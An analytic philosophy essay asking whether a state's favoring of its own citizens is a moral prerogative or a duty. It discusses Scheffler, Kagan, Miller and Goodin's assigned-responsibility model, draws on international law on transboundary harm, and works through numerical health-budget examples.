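# Whether a State's Favoring of Its Own Citizens Is a Genuine Prerogative

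## What it would mean for a state to have a prerogative

Compatriot partiality means giving the interests of fellow citizens or nationals priority over the comparable interests of foreigners. Governments practise it whenever they spend money on their own people that would do more for needier people elsewhere, and most of the public thinks this is permissible. Philosophers disagree about what could justify it. Two well-known answers appeared in the same issue of the journal *Ethics*. The political theorist David Miller defended a tie among fellow nationals, while Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, traced the special treatment of compatriots to duties that everyone owes to everyone.

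Suppose a health ministry has money for one more programme. It can fund a treatment at home that will save 10 citizens, or a vaccination campaign in a poorer country that will save 200 people, none of them citizens. If each life counts the same, the money should go abroad. Many people would still say the ministry may spend it at home, and some would say it must. These are different claims, and an argument for one may well not support the other.

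### Duties and reasons

A person owes general duties to all people simply because they are people, and special duties only to particular people because of some relation to them. Goodin, who borrows the terms from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives family, friends, pupils and patients as the standard cases of people owed special duties, and notes that fellow countrymen are usually added. He also retells a story William Godwin told in 1793, in which your house is on fire and you have time to rescue either a great public benefactor who was visiting or your own mother. Godwin chose the benefactor and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". Goodin remarks that people now mostly use the story to argue against Godwin.

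Special duties can arise in several ways. If the ministry has promised a patient the treatment, or made him ill through negligence, it owes him something it does not owe everyone, whatever his nationality. An associative duty, by contrast, rests on the relationship itself. Some writers defend national partiality by arguing that compatriots have claims on one another because they have all contributed to a common enterprise. In *Associative Duties and Global Justice* (2010), Jonathan Seglow does not count this as an associative argument, because the claims rest entirely on the contributions, not on the prior relationship.

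Reasons can also be divided into agent-neutral and agent-relative ones. In Thomas Nagel's version, which Shelly Kagan reports in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, an agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone, while an agent-relative reason applies only to people whom the matter concerns in the right way. In Nagel's examples, anyone has a reason to want my headache to stop, but if I badly want to become a first-rate pianist, that gives me a reason to practise and gives other people very little reason to care whether I do. "See that people do not die of preventable disease" is agent-neutral in this sense and applies to every government alike. "Look after your own citizens" is agent-relative because it gives the French government a reason to look after the French and the Japanese government a reason to look after the Japanese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for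 Action* lists three main ways of drawing the distinction, not all compatible with one another. For compatriots, a rough test is enough, on which a reason is agent-relative if its statement has to refer back to the agent who has it.

### Scheffler's prerogative

A prerogative is a moral permission to do less than the impartially best thing. It is not a duty, since its holder may decline to use it, and it is not quite a reason either. The standard account comes from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Scheffler uses "consequentialism" for the view that the right act is always the one with the best overall outcome, judged impersonally. He objects that this view requires people to give time to their own projects, and to the people they love, in strict proportion to the impersonal value of doing so, although nobody comes to care about things in that way. He therefore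 proposes an "agent-centred prerogative" to depart from that proportion, within limits.

The limits took some thought. Scheffler considers a "protected zone", in which an agent does what is best half of the time and whatever he likes for the other half, and rejects it. It would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and nothing would restrain the egoist. He prefers to compare two amounts. One is the shortfall, meaning how much worse the outcome is overall if the agent declines to do the best thing. The other is the sacrifice that doing the best thing would cost the agent. With M for the largest ratio that morality tolerates (the 1982 text describes it in words and has no symbol), the agent may decline as long as

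shortfall ≤ M × sacrifice.

Suppose the agent can give other people 10 by sacrificing 2. If she refuses, the shortfall is 10 − 2 = 8. She may refuse if 8 ≤ M × 2, that is, if M is at least 4. If M is 3, she has to make the sacrifice.

Kagan found Scheffler's wording "rather garbled" and restated the idea more simply: the agent may decline if the loss to others is no more than M times the agent's own gain from declining. Scheffler put it much the same way in a 1992 essay. On that version the comparison is 10 against 2, so M must be at least 5. The two thresholds always differ by exactly one, because the loss to others equals the shortfall plus the agent's sacrifice. The same value of M therefore means different things on the two versions. Impartiality is M = 1 on the later version and M = 0 on the earlier one, where M = 1 already lets agents count their own losses double. The compatriot weight,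 k, works like the later M. It is the number by which one multiplies a citizen's benefit before comparing it with a foreigner's, so a ministry that prefers 10 citizens to 200 foreigners needs a k of at least 20.

Scheffler never fixes M, and he calls the appearance of mathematical precision "wholly artificial". On his view, an agent who wants to make the sacrifice always may, and her act is then supererogatory, meaning good beyond what morality demands. The prerogative applies even when the agent knows that something else would do more good. It therefore differs from the argument, long made by consequentialists such as Henry Sidgwick, that people do the most good by attending mainly to themselves and those close to them, whose needs they know best. Scheffler answers that this argument leaves the requirement to do the best thing in place and adds only a conjecture about what the best thing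 usually is.

Kagan objected that the formula counts the size of the loss to others but ignores whether the agent causes it. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But an M large enough to excuse them would apparently also let them kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replied that the two losses are not really equal. Money gained by murder comes with horror, self-loathing and the risk of prison, so going without it is a much smaller loss than giving up money one already has. He also explored adding a ban on harming people to achieve less than the best result. The first reply seems decent in the uncle case, but it relies on burdens that a human being bears. It is less clear what the equivalent burdens would be for a government, or whether a government sacrifices anything of its own when patients go without.

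### Three claims that people run together

The sentence "a state may put its own citizens first" can carry any of these:

1. A state is free to favor its own citizens.
2. A state must favor its own citizens.
3. A state's reason for favoring them is basic, and does not derive from something it owes to everyone.

It is easy to confuse a permission to favor fellow citizens with a duty to do so. Goodin begins his account of the conventional wisdom with the assumption that people *owe* more to fellow countrymen, then illustrates it with the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's line that a state "may legitimately consult the welfare of its own citizens rather than that of aliens". Cardozo's "may" is weaker than "owe". Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, describes nationalists as holding that members of a nation are "permitted or even required" to be partial to one another. The words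 "or even" mark an important step from a permission to a duty.

A state has a prerogative to favor its own citizens if it may favor them but does not have to. If it must favor them, then presumably it may, but the reverse does not follow. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, Thomas Hurka describes a case in which you can save either your own child or two strangers. Some think that you may save your child, and others think that you have to and that saving the strangers would be wrong.

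A strong agent-relative reason for a state to help its own citizens is not enough to give it a prerogative to favor them, even if that reason outweighs the greater good abroad. Kagan identified the problem when he examined Nagel's theory. If the agent-relative reason outweighs the agent-neutral one, it is mysterious how the agent could still be free to make the sacrifice, since she would be acting against the stronger reason. Similarly, a tie to citizens strong enough to justify the ministry's funding the treatment at home would also seem to forbid the vaccination campaign. Hurka's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one solution, a factor that only permits. Such a factor can defeat a requirement to do the most good without creating a requirement of its own, and Hurka reads Scheffler's prerogative this way. A defender of a prerogative for states would therefore have to show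 that the tie among compatriots only permits favoring them, and most people who write about compatriots do not describe the tie that way.

The claim that the reason is basic is a separate matter, because a duty with agent-relative content can have an agent-neutral ground. The rule "each state for its own" is agent-relative in content, since it sets a different aim for each government. Its justification could still be agent-neutral, because perhaps people everywhere would be better protected if each government answered for a definite population than if all governments answered vaguely for everybody. Goodin mentions rules of this kind in a footnote, under the name "rule of universal partiality", with "everyone ought to take care of his own children" as an example, and a variant of the idea supports his own theory. Sidgwick made a similar argument earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia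 of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, he tried to show that the ordinary view of special duties only appears to conflict with the impartiality of utilitarianism.

McMahan draws the same distinction for a different purpose. He argues against the idea that reasons for partiality come from the personal point of view, where Scheffler looks for the rationale of his prerogative. McMahan objects that a mother has special duties to her son whether or not she cares about him. These duties must then come from their relationship, an objective fact that anyone could in principle recognize, even though the duties fall on her alone. If he is right, Scheffler's rationale might support a permission to favor one's own but could not support a duty to do so.

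The ground of the duty determines how it responds when circumstances change. Suppose the case for spending at home is that governments know their own patients best. If experts run the vaccination campaign abroad and the ministry has good evidence of its results, that case has little force here, even if it is sound as a general rule. Hurka's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point about private giving, that a well-off person cannot really doubt that $1,000 will do more for people it saves from starvation than for his own family. Such evidence does not weaken a duty that rests on the compatriot relationship itself, though other duties may still outweigh it.

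### What a state could not waive

Miller and Goodin disagree about what justifies favoring compatriots. Both often come up in arguments about what states are allowed to do, but they write mainly about duties rather than prerogatives. Miller argues that people may owe more to their compatriots than to strangers simply because they are compatriots. Goodin speaks of a duty to protect compatriots against attack, even when they are abroad, and a duty to provide them with a minimum of basic necessities.

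The difference shows if the ministry decides to pay for the vaccinations. If it has a prerogative, it has chosen not to use a permission, and the patients at home may be disappointed but cannot complain that it ignored a duty to put them first. If it had a duty to favor them, and nothing weightier overrode that duty, it has wronged them, because it was not free to be generous with the money. Seglow insists that associative duties are binding in this way. If they were supererogatory, he argues, it would be hard to tell them apart from "mere permissions", and people do not experience care for their own as optional. Many of them regard giving to overseas charities as the optional extra.

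A prerogative of Scheffler's kind allows more, even after a promise. Scheffler suggests that someone who takes on an obligation voluntarily ordinarily loses the freedom to neglect it for her own benefit, but may still neglect it for the sake of a better outcome overall. By that standard, a ministry that had promised the treatment to its 10 patients could break its promise to save the 200, which is much more than most defenders of compatriot partiality would accept.

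A permission to favor compatriots also need not rest on the value of the compatriot relationship. Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, point out that individuals may have quite general prerogatives, for instance to pursue their own projects or choose their own charities, and may use them to favor compatriots. A person with such a prerogative could equally spend the money on a boat. So a politician who says that the country is free to help foreigners or not, as it pleases, is claiming a prerogative. Miller's and Goodin's arguments for duties would not establish that prerogative, even if they succeeded.

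### Nations and states

The word "compatriot" is also ambiguous. Brighouse and Swift note that it sometimes means a fellow national, who belongs to the same national community, and sometimes a fellow citizen, who belongs to the same state. A state is a political organization with a government and a legal membership. A nation is harder to define. On McMahan's account, its members usually share several things, such as a history, territory, language, religion or culture, though no single one is essential. Most adult members must also recognize one another as sharing an identity. Miller's definition, which Brighouse and Swift quote, does not require legal membership. It begins with a community "constituted by mutual belief, extended in history, active in character".

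Miller insists on distinguishing nationality from citizenship. Goodin sets the distinction aside in his first footnote and uses the two terms interchangeably. This does little harm to his argument, since he thinks nationality as such is not what ultimately matters. But the distinction matters a great deal for a theory that rests on the national tie, because people's fellow nationals and fellow citizens are often different groups. McMahan mentions the many nationalists in Quebec and Scotland who want no separate state. Such a nationalist in Quebec has one set of fellow nationals and a much larger set of fellow citizens, and the health ministry in Ottawa answers to the larger set. If shared nationality were the whole reason for the ministry's partiality, it would be unclear which nation's members should come first, or why an emigrant who had kept the national identity but given up citizenship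 should count for less than a citizen who had never felt part of the nation. Because states control the budgets, an argument from nationality needs a further premise about why a state should act on national ties.

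## Where law protects foreigners more than citizens

The health ministry was choosing whom to help, but states also impose burdens, and the law often protects foreigners from these better than it protects citizens. Goodin opens his argument with this evidence because he thinks it challenges the usual view of what compatriots owe one another. He takes domestic public law as a guide to what a state may do to its own people, and public international law as a guide to what it may do to foreigners. In both, he prefers long-standing custom to treaties and statutes, which a few people can make in a hurry.

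### Burdens and benefits

A government may take a citizen's property for public purposes, even abroad, if it pays compensation. It may not do the same to a foreigner's property abroad, or to foreign goods passing through the country. In Goodin's example, Britain needs a ship to supply troops in the South Atlantic. It may requisition a British-registered ship in Dutch waters but, except in an extreme emergency, not a Dutch ship in British waters. A government may conscript citizens who live abroad, but not foreigners who live in its territory. It may also tax the foreign earnings of citizens who live abroad, but not those of foreigners who live abroad.

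Other examples involve damage. A state may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory, even if this disadvantages citizens downstream, but not if the river crosses a border and the people downstream are foreigners. It may let a factory emit fumes that injure citizens, but not fumes that drift over the border and injure foreigners. It may also cap the compensation that injured citizens can recover. By Goodin's figure, the American Price-Anderson Act capped the liability of civilian reactor operators at $560 million. He argues that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and contaminated Canada, international law would not have held Canadian victims to that limit.

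His broadest example comes from the 1955 edition of Lassa Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard treatise. According to Oppenheim, international law leaves a state free to treat its own citizens arbitrarily, but requires it to protect foreigners in its territory by "ordinary standards of civilization". A state cannot excuse a failure to protect foreigners by pointing out that it gives its own citizens no such protection.

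The law favors citizens in other respects. Without a treaty, a state has no duty to protect foreigners abroad, as it does its citizens, and no legal duty to relieve their need. Foreigners usually cannot vote or hold office. Parts of the United States once barred them from working as dentists, teachers, pharmacists and peddlers, and Britain barred them from piloting ships in harbor. Some states do not let them own land. Goodin does not say which pattern is more common, and his argument requires only that both exist.

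### Magnified and multiplied duties

The law gives a state stronger duties to help its own citizens than to help foreigners, but it does not give the state stronger duties to avoid harming its citizens. This conflicts with the common idea that a special relationship magnifies duties people already have. On this view, it is wrong to let anyone starve, but worse to let a relative or a compatriot starve. Goodin points out that such a magnifier should strengthen both positive duties, which are duties to help, and negative duties, which are duties not to harm.

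Suppose a state can site a factory so that its fumes injure either 10 citizens or 10 foreigners across the border. If the compatriot weight, k, is 20 and applies to every interest a person has, the injuries to citizens count 20 times as much, and the state should send the fumes abroad. On Goodin's account of the law, however, the state may injure the citizens but not the foreigners.

A defender of k could apply it only to benefits. Goodin quotes the philosopher Henry Shue's version of the conventional view, on which compatriots take priority "at least in the case of duties to aid". This fits the facts better, but it doesn't explain why shared citizenship should add weight to relieving a person's hunger and not to protecting his lungs from harm.

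Another idea is that relationships multiply duties by creating new ones. Goodin has no duty, even a weak one, to let Dick Merelman live in a room in his house until they sign a lease. But contracts also create new duties not to harm the other party, for instance by cutting off supplies or labor. If the tie among compatriots worked like this, they should have extra protections against one another, but the law seems to give them fewer. It is also hard to see why anyone would want a relationship that exposed them to harms from which strangers are safe.

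Goodin offers a way to repair both ideas. A relationship usually binds both sides, so if my compatriots owe me special help, I owe it to them too, and the state may collect what I owe. Taxes and conscription are then what each person owes in return for others' duty to help him. Dams, fumes and liability caps fit this account less easily. Goodin allows that a long enough explanation might show that these, too, benefit everyone. People would then accept the whole arrangement because they gain more than they lose and cannot have the gains without the losses.

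Goodin argues that this repair turns both ideas into a third, that the state is a mutual-benefit society. Such a society may impose hardships on its members if some good comes of them. Outsiders have no claim on its benefits, and it may not make them carry its burdens. This view matches much of the legal pattern. It also distinguishes declining to help an outsider from injuring one, which, according to Kagan, Scheffler's formula for a prerogative failed to do.

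### Who belongs to the society

The mutual-benefit model has trouble explaining who counts as a member. On this model, the members should be the people whose cooperation produces the benefits, whatever passports they hold. Foreign workers who have lived in a country for years often contribute more than they receive, yet many states deny them much of what citizens get. Some people born with severe disabilities will receive more than they contribute throughout their lives, yet they are citizens, and most people think they should be.

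Goodin rejects the reply that everybody would want insurance against such a disability, because people already born without it have no self-interested reason to join the scheme. He concedes that keeping exact accounts of who benefits whom would be unworkable, and that citizenship might serve as a convenient substitute. But correcting for long-settled workers and for lifelong disability would be easy. States make neither correction, and the one for lifelong disability would horrify most people.

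The disability case seems more damaging to the model than the case of foreign workers. A defender of the model can agree that states exploit foreign workers and use the model to explain why this is wrong, so that case counts against the model only as a description of how states behave. In the disability case, the model recommends something that most people reject. Subtler arguments from fair return among citizens would have to deal with this problem as well. Goodin himself abandons mutual benefit and treats special duties as general duties that have fallen to particular states.

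### From law to morality

This argument depends on using law as a proxy for morality. Goodin admits that the correspondence is "obviously less than perfect", but he thinks custom records the settled judgments of many people over a long time. He therefore wants to use custom roughly as John Rawls used considered moral judgments in "reflective equilibrium", the process of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit.

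International custom is doubtful evidence here, since it consists largely of what governments have come to accept from one another. The rule about the Dutch ship protects the Netherlands as well as the shipowner. Goodin's own notes trace the rules on taxation and conscription to personal sovereignty over citizens wherever they are and territorial sovereignty over whoever is in the country. The international lawyer Peter-Tobias Stoll, quoted in a note to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), similarly bases the ban on cross-border pollution on each state's interest in its own territory. If he is right, we may learn from the ban what governments owe each other, but very little about whether a foreigner's health matters more than a citizen's.

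Authority also complicates the inference. A parent may make her own child wash the dishes but may not make the neighbor's child do it, and this doesn't mean she owes the neighbor's child more. Conscription and taxation look similar, because the state treats citizens and foreigners differently according to whom it has standing to command.

In the example about arbitrary treatment, Goodin relies on international law, although he said that he would use domestic law to find out what a state may do to its citizens. International law for a long time had few rules on that subject, but this did not make arbitrary treatment acceptable under a state's own constitution. The rule for foreigners was itself not very settled. Goodin reports that before 1940 many lawyers, mostly in Europe and Latin America, thought that a state did foreigners no wrong if it treated them as well as its own nationals.

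### Which examples still hold

Human rights treaties, some of them older than Goodin's 1988 article, have limited what states may do to their own people. In *James and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that taking nationals' property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate, though owners have no right to full compensation in every case. For states bound by such treaties, the claim that they may treat citizens arbitrarily was already out of date in 1988.

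The same judgment supports a milder version of Goodin's point about property. The European treaty refers to "the general principles of international law", and the Court held that these do not apply when a state takes property from its own nationals. It relied partly on the drafting history. *James and Others v. The United Kingdom* recounts that the governments' representatives agreed in 1952 that those principles required compensation for non-nationals. The judges added that a state might well have legitimate reason to ask nationals to bear a greater burden in the public interest. Six judges, including Bindschedler-Robert and Gölcüklü, wrote separately that the reasoning on nationals was on the whole "far from convincing". Foreign owners kept a firmer right to compensation. But a duty to compensate them presupposes that a state may sometimes take their property, so Goodin's rule about ships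 and goods in transit does not extend to everything foreigners own.

Conscription was never a clean case. Goodin notes that the United States drafts foreigners who live there permanently, despite the older international rule.

His rules on rivers and fumes have survived with qualifications. The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies and develops international law, require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and states have to tolerate smaller effects. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state that takes proper care does not breach it if an accident still happens. Neighboring states are entitled to consultation but have no veto. The articles also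 exclude harm from monetary or social policy, so they are much narrower than a general rule against harming foreigners.

The asymmetry remains within those limits, because the Commission deliberately excluded activities that can cause harm only in the state where they take place. The Commission also recalls the *Alabama* arbitration, in which Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal was uneasy about this national standard and seems to have preferred the broader American one. This supports Goodin because it suggests that a state cannot excuse carelessness toward foreigners by being equally careless at home.

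The articles have limited legal force. The General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), although the International Court of Justice had already recognized the underlying principle of prevention as part of international law. The articles leave out domestic harm, but that does not give states permission to cause it. In 1996, for example, India's Supreme Court held that the polluter-pays principle had become part of the country's environmental law (cited in the Commission's 2006 commentary). Whether a government may let industrial pollution harm its own citizens now depends a good deal on the country.

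The law on liability caps has changed the most. The International Law Commission accepted in 2006 that states may limit what operators pay, and that compensation can be adequate even if it is less than full, provided it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. A cap may keep a useful but dangerous industry going, and it can be a fair exchange for a rule that spares victims from having to prove fault. A cap set too low, however, in effect permits operators to pollute. Under a principle of equality, foreign victims should have remedies no worse than those of domestic victims of the same accident, but the commentary acknowledges that this guarantees foreigners very little where citizens get very little. The 2006 principles are not binding, and the Commission did not try to establish how far they reflect custom.

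Binding rules now cover something close to Goodin's reactor case. Under the 1997 *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, a state with a nuclear installation must ensure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) are available after an accident, or half that during a transitional period. It must distribute this money without discrimination by nationality, domicile or residence. The United States ratified the convention in 2008 and Canada in 2017, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada Ratifies Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*. Although Goodin was describing the background rules that apply without a treaty, the two countries in his example have agreed to treat victims on both sides of the border alike, which suggests there is no settled judgment that foreigners should do better.

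### Sacrifices among members

Goodin moves quickly from the claim that relationships bind both sides to the claim that each side must benefit on balance. An associative theorist can accept the first claim and reject the second. One sister may ask another for help that she could not ask of a stranger. Neither keeps track of what the other owes, and being unable to repay the help does not end the relationship. If the tie among compatriots is like this, it can explain why the state may tax and conscript citizens for one another's sake, and why a citizen with a severe disability has a full claim on the rest. The failure of the mutual-benefit model does not count against this view. The two are different kinds of theory by Seglow's test, on which a claim that rests on contributions is not associative.

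The explanation works less well for fumes and liability caps. A sister may ask her brother for a loan, but being his sister does not entitle her to poison his well. An associative theorist would probably do better to say that a state wrongs its citizens when it lets a factory injure them for profit, and that the laws Goodin cites on this point were unjust. Some sacrifices might still count as shared, such as losing farmland to a reservoir that supplies the whole country, but each would need its own defence.

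With resident foreigners, it is harder to say which relationship should matter. *The Ethics of Membership in Multicultural Societies* distinguishes the claims people have on each other as human beings from those they have as members of a shared society, which come from belonging and attachment to that society and its territory. A foreign worker who has lived in a country for 20 years may well belong to its society in this sense without sharing its nationality. He pays its taxes, and Goodin notes that a state may require resident foreigners to serve in local police forces and fire brigades. If belonging explains why other members may ask this of him, it should arguably also entitle him to what they receive.

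## Goodin's case for partiality as assigned responsibility

Goodin starts by assuming that everyone has general duties to everyone else, both to help and to avoid doing harm. He argues that people can often carry out these duties best by putting particular agents in charge of particular people. A state's special duties to its citizens are then "distributed general duties", meaning what everybody owes those people, with one government responsible for providing it. Goodin calls this the assigned responsibility model. It does not rest on belonging or any other tie among compatriots. He finds something close to it in the 18th-century philosopher Christian Wolff, who thought that each nation should care for itself as part of a scheme for the common good of all nations.

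On this theory, special duties get all their moral force from general duties. General duties can therefore override them, at least at the margins or in exceptional circumstances.

### From the beach to the hospital

Suppose people have a general duty to save a drowning swimmer if nobody else can. If you are alone on the beach when someone gets into trouble, the duty falls on you without anyone appointing you. Now suppose several hundred people are on the beach, none of them related to the swimmer, noticeably closer to her, or better in the water. If they all rush in, they will get in one another's way, and several people may drown instead of one. But if the beach has a lifeguard, the duty falls on him, and everybody else should keep clear.

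Goodin insists that the lifeguard's special responsibility comes entirely from his appointment, not from the swimming ability that presumably got him the job. An Olympic swimmer sunbathing nearby may be better qualified, but the rescue is still the lifeguard's job. This matters for states because a general duty often doesn't specify who should carry it out, and the rule that assigns it may be largely arbitrary. An accident of birth can assign a person to one government rather than another, but that government's responsibility for her is just as real.

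In the abstract of a later talk to the Stockholm philosophy colloquium, Goodin argues that people have no general duty to help others do their duty, but arguably have a duty to let them do it. They owe this primarily to the people who would benefit from the others doing their duty. On that view, the bathers should stay out of the water for the swimmer's sake, not because the lifeguard has a right to be left alone. If the lifeguard turns out to be incompetent, he presumably has no complaint when someone else steps in.

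Putting one agent in charge can help for several reasons. Specialists get better at their work. Many jobs also require a lot of information about each case, and nobody can absorb the details of a great many cases at once. The information is also what Goodin calls lumpy, so a doctor who has read half of a patient's notes may have missed the half that matters. Some processes work only if each person has a champion. Goodin's examples are trials in which opposing lawyers argue the two sides, and the psychological development of children.

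Goodin imagines a hospital with n patients in which every doctor gives each patient one nth of her time. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there are 20 doctors, 200 patients and an eight-hour day. Each doctor sees each patient for 2.4 minutes, so each patient gets 20 visits totaling 48 minutes. If each doctor instead takes 10 patients, each patient still gets 48 minutes, but from one person who knows the case. Some doctors are better than others, so patients have reason to care whose list they are on, but Goodin says that "any one is better than all at once".

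The points about specialization and information carry over to governments fairly well. A health ministry usually knows its own hospitals, languages and medical records much better than another country's. The comparison with lawyers fits less well. It partly holds, because a foreigner whom a host state mistreats usually has to ask his home government to complain for him. But a trial has a judge who is supposed to ignore which side is stronger, and there is often no judge when states bargain over trade or fishing rights. A powerful state's citizens may then do well simply because their advocate is powerful.

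### Matching people to protectors

On Goodin's view, borders assign each person one protector, or more strictly, they give a state's officials special responsibility for her. Sometimes an institution makes this assignment deliberately. Goodin's example is the Trusteeship Council, the United Nations body that supervised certain territories that did not govern themselves. More often the assignment results from historical accident and convention. Either way, it has to settle both who is responsible for a person and what they must do for her. Even a parent's duty to give a child a healthy diet, for example, is vague until somebody works out what a healthy diet contains.

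Nationality can still matter on this account. People may have good reasons to want a border that groups them with others of their own kind, ranging from easier administration to deep psychological attachments. Goodin counts these as reasons for drawing the border in one place rather than another, but not as the source of anyone's special duties. If people enjoy helping one another, it may be sensible to make them responsible for one another, but only because they'll do the job better.

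The model fits much of the law that Goodin began with, since each state looks after its own citizens, may ask sacrifices of them, and has no ordinary claim on other states for help. It also makes sense of the difference between helping and harming, because only helping needs coordination. Several hundred bathers cannot all rescue the same swimmer, but they can all refrain from pushing her under. A state can therefore leave most of the work of helping foreigners to their own governments while keeping its full duty not to harm them.

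But by the same reasoning, a state also keeps its full duty not to harm its own citizens. Being appointed as a lifeguard doesn't permit someone to hold swimmers under water. So the model gives a state no general excuse for letting a factory poison people who live nearby.

A state's duty to citizens with severe disabilities is hard to explain on the mutual-benefit model, but not on Goodin's. On his account, a state is responsible for the people assigned to it whether or not they contribute, and abandoning them would be shirking that responsibility.

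Goodin's account is harder to apply to foreign workers who have settled permanently. Goodin suggests that a host state may deny foreigners political rights, presumably because they have access to politics at home. That seems reasonable for someone on a two-year contract. After 20 years, though, a worker's home government may know almost nothing about him, while the host government knows his address, earnings and medical history. If governments are assigned responsibility for people partly because they have information about them, responsibility for this worker ought to pass to the host state.

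### When serving one's own meets more needs

Some illustrative numbers make the argument easier to examine. Two states, A and B, each have 10 people who need one unit of care, and each has 10 units to give. A unit meets the need with probability 0.9 at home and 0.6 abroad, and a second unit adds nothing. If each state serves only its own people, they can expect to meet

(10 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.9) = 18 needs.

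If each state spends half its budget at home and half abroad, each meets 4.5 needs at home and 3 abroad, for a total of 15 across the two states.

Even meeting 15 needs depends on the two governments agreeing who will treat whom. If each picks its patients at random, on average five of the 20 people will get two units and five will get none. If only the better unit counts for anyone who gets two, the governments meet only 12 needs. The extra loss comes from a lack of coordination, as it does with the crowd of rescuers in the water.

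Each government in this example does best by serving only its own citizens, even though none gives them extra weight (the compatriot weight, k, is 1 throughout). An observer might easily mistake this for real partiality. Since a unit is 1.5 times as effective at home, a government should send it abroad only if the foreigner's need is more than 1.5 times as great. A government with a k of 1.5 would behave the same way if care worked equally well everywhere.

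The argument depends mostly on the gap between 0.9 and 0.6, which is an empirical fact that can change. If foreign agencies, or AI systems working for them, learned to serve people abroad just as well, a coordinated even split would also meet 18 needs.

### Two levels of decision

A hospital doctor who hears that a patient on a colleague's list is sicker than any of hers should not simply abandon her round. If every doctor did this, the system of lists would break down and patients would lose the benefit of having an assigned doctor. But she may well think the lists are badly drawn up, and she can say so to whoever makes them.

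Goodin compares his theory to indirect consequentialism, on which people judge rules and roles by their results but normally follow them without working out the results of each act. Officials likewise keep to their assigned responsibilities, while the question of who should be responsible for whom belongs to another level and, as he says, another forum. That question always remains open, because the point of assigning responsibility is to get the job done. In the meantime, it is almost always better to let the appointed people do the job. The exceptions are cases of clear and gross incompetence, as when a lifeguard is plainly botching a rescue.

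So a civil servant who runs clinics at home should not quietly divert their vaccines to a needier country. A parliament that sets the aid budget, or a conference that drafts a treaty on refugees, is in a different position because its job is to assign responsibilities and resources.

Assigning responsibility in this way is attractive for hospitals and beaches, where managers can change the assignments. It is less clear who would do this for states. No authority above them can replace a bad government or move money from a rich treasury to a poor one. Governments have to do most of the reassigning themselves, and they negotiate as advocates for their own citizens. A state with far more than its share therefore has a strong reason, as an advocate, to leave things as they are.

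Goodin argues that one of citizens' more important duties is to organize politically so that their community as a whole does its part, and that they need not try to do everything themselves. He uses this to answer the worry that well-off Swedish parents should perhaps send all their own food to starving people in Africa whom nobody else will feed, since the parents know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't. Goodin thinks they may feed their children and press Sweden to help. This avoids the absurd result, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that pressing Sweden is likely to fail.

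### The badly off in charge of the badly off

Suppose each state still has 10 people, but A has 18 units and B has only 2. If each treats only its own people, A meets 9 needs and has 8 units left over, while B meets 1.8. The total falls to 10.8. If A uses its 8 spare units to treat people in B, it meets another 4.8 needs there, and the total rises to 15.6.

As Goodin reports it, Miller objected that it is wrong to put the badly off in charge of the badly off and the well off in charge of the well off. Miller returned to the objection in his 1995 book *On Nationality*, which *David Miller's Nationalism* (Seven 2017) discusses at length. He argued that when a beach has a convention of appointing lifeguards, the appointment is not purely arbitrary, so everyone has good reason to think that keeping clear will serve the swimmer best. Nobody has similar grounds for confidence about states, he argued,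 because they differ greatly in their ability to protect people. He asked why anyone who looked at the matter from a global perspective would make Somalis responsible for other Somalis' rights and welfare.

Goodin replies that this is a criticism of the borders from within his own model. If the purpose of assigning people to states is to discharge general duties efficiently, each state needs enough resources to do its job. If some states have many people and little money, somebody should reallocate the money. If a state cannot do the job at all, others should help or reconstitute it. He adds that this requires no special theory of justice between nations, since it follows from the reason for having special duties.

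The example supports Goodin, and it also favors funding B's government over treating B's people directly. Suppose that A gives its 8 spare units to B's government. B then has 10 units, uses them at its own success rate of 0.9, and meets 9 needs, which brings the total back up to 18. Even if some of the transfer is lost to waste or corruption, A should run the clinics itself only if B would lose more than a third of the units, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is A's success rate when it treats B's people. A state's failure to meet its assigned responsibility is therefore not always a reason for foreigners to take over.

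Seven thinks that Miller misread the lifeguard example, and in one sense this seems right, because the model does not imply that every existing assignment is a good one. But most people who favor compatriots believe that rich states may do so now, with the borders and budgets that exist. Even if Goodin's reply succeeds, his theory does not support this belief, because it justifies partiality only after a large redistribution of wealth.

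Seven also considers the complaint that an account like Goodin's could not motivate people to redistribute anything, and answers that the complaint confuses motivation with justification. I may have good reason to give my money away and still not feel like doing it. But the two are harder to separate in a theory based on efficiency. If taxpayers will fund hospitals only for people they regard as their own, that affects how effective different arrangements would be. Whoever assigns responsibilities therefore has to take the taxpayers' attitude into account, even though it doesn't show that they are right.

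How much reallocation does the theory require? In the example, it takes nothing from A's citizens, because A had no use for its spare units. Even a government with a k of 1,000 could justify sending them abroad. But suppose that A has only 10 units, with none to spare, and that needs in B are twice as serious. A unit then does 0.9 units of good at home and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 abroad. B can treat two of its own people, so if A aims to do the most good, it should treat two of its citizens, leave eight untreated, and send the other 8 units to B.

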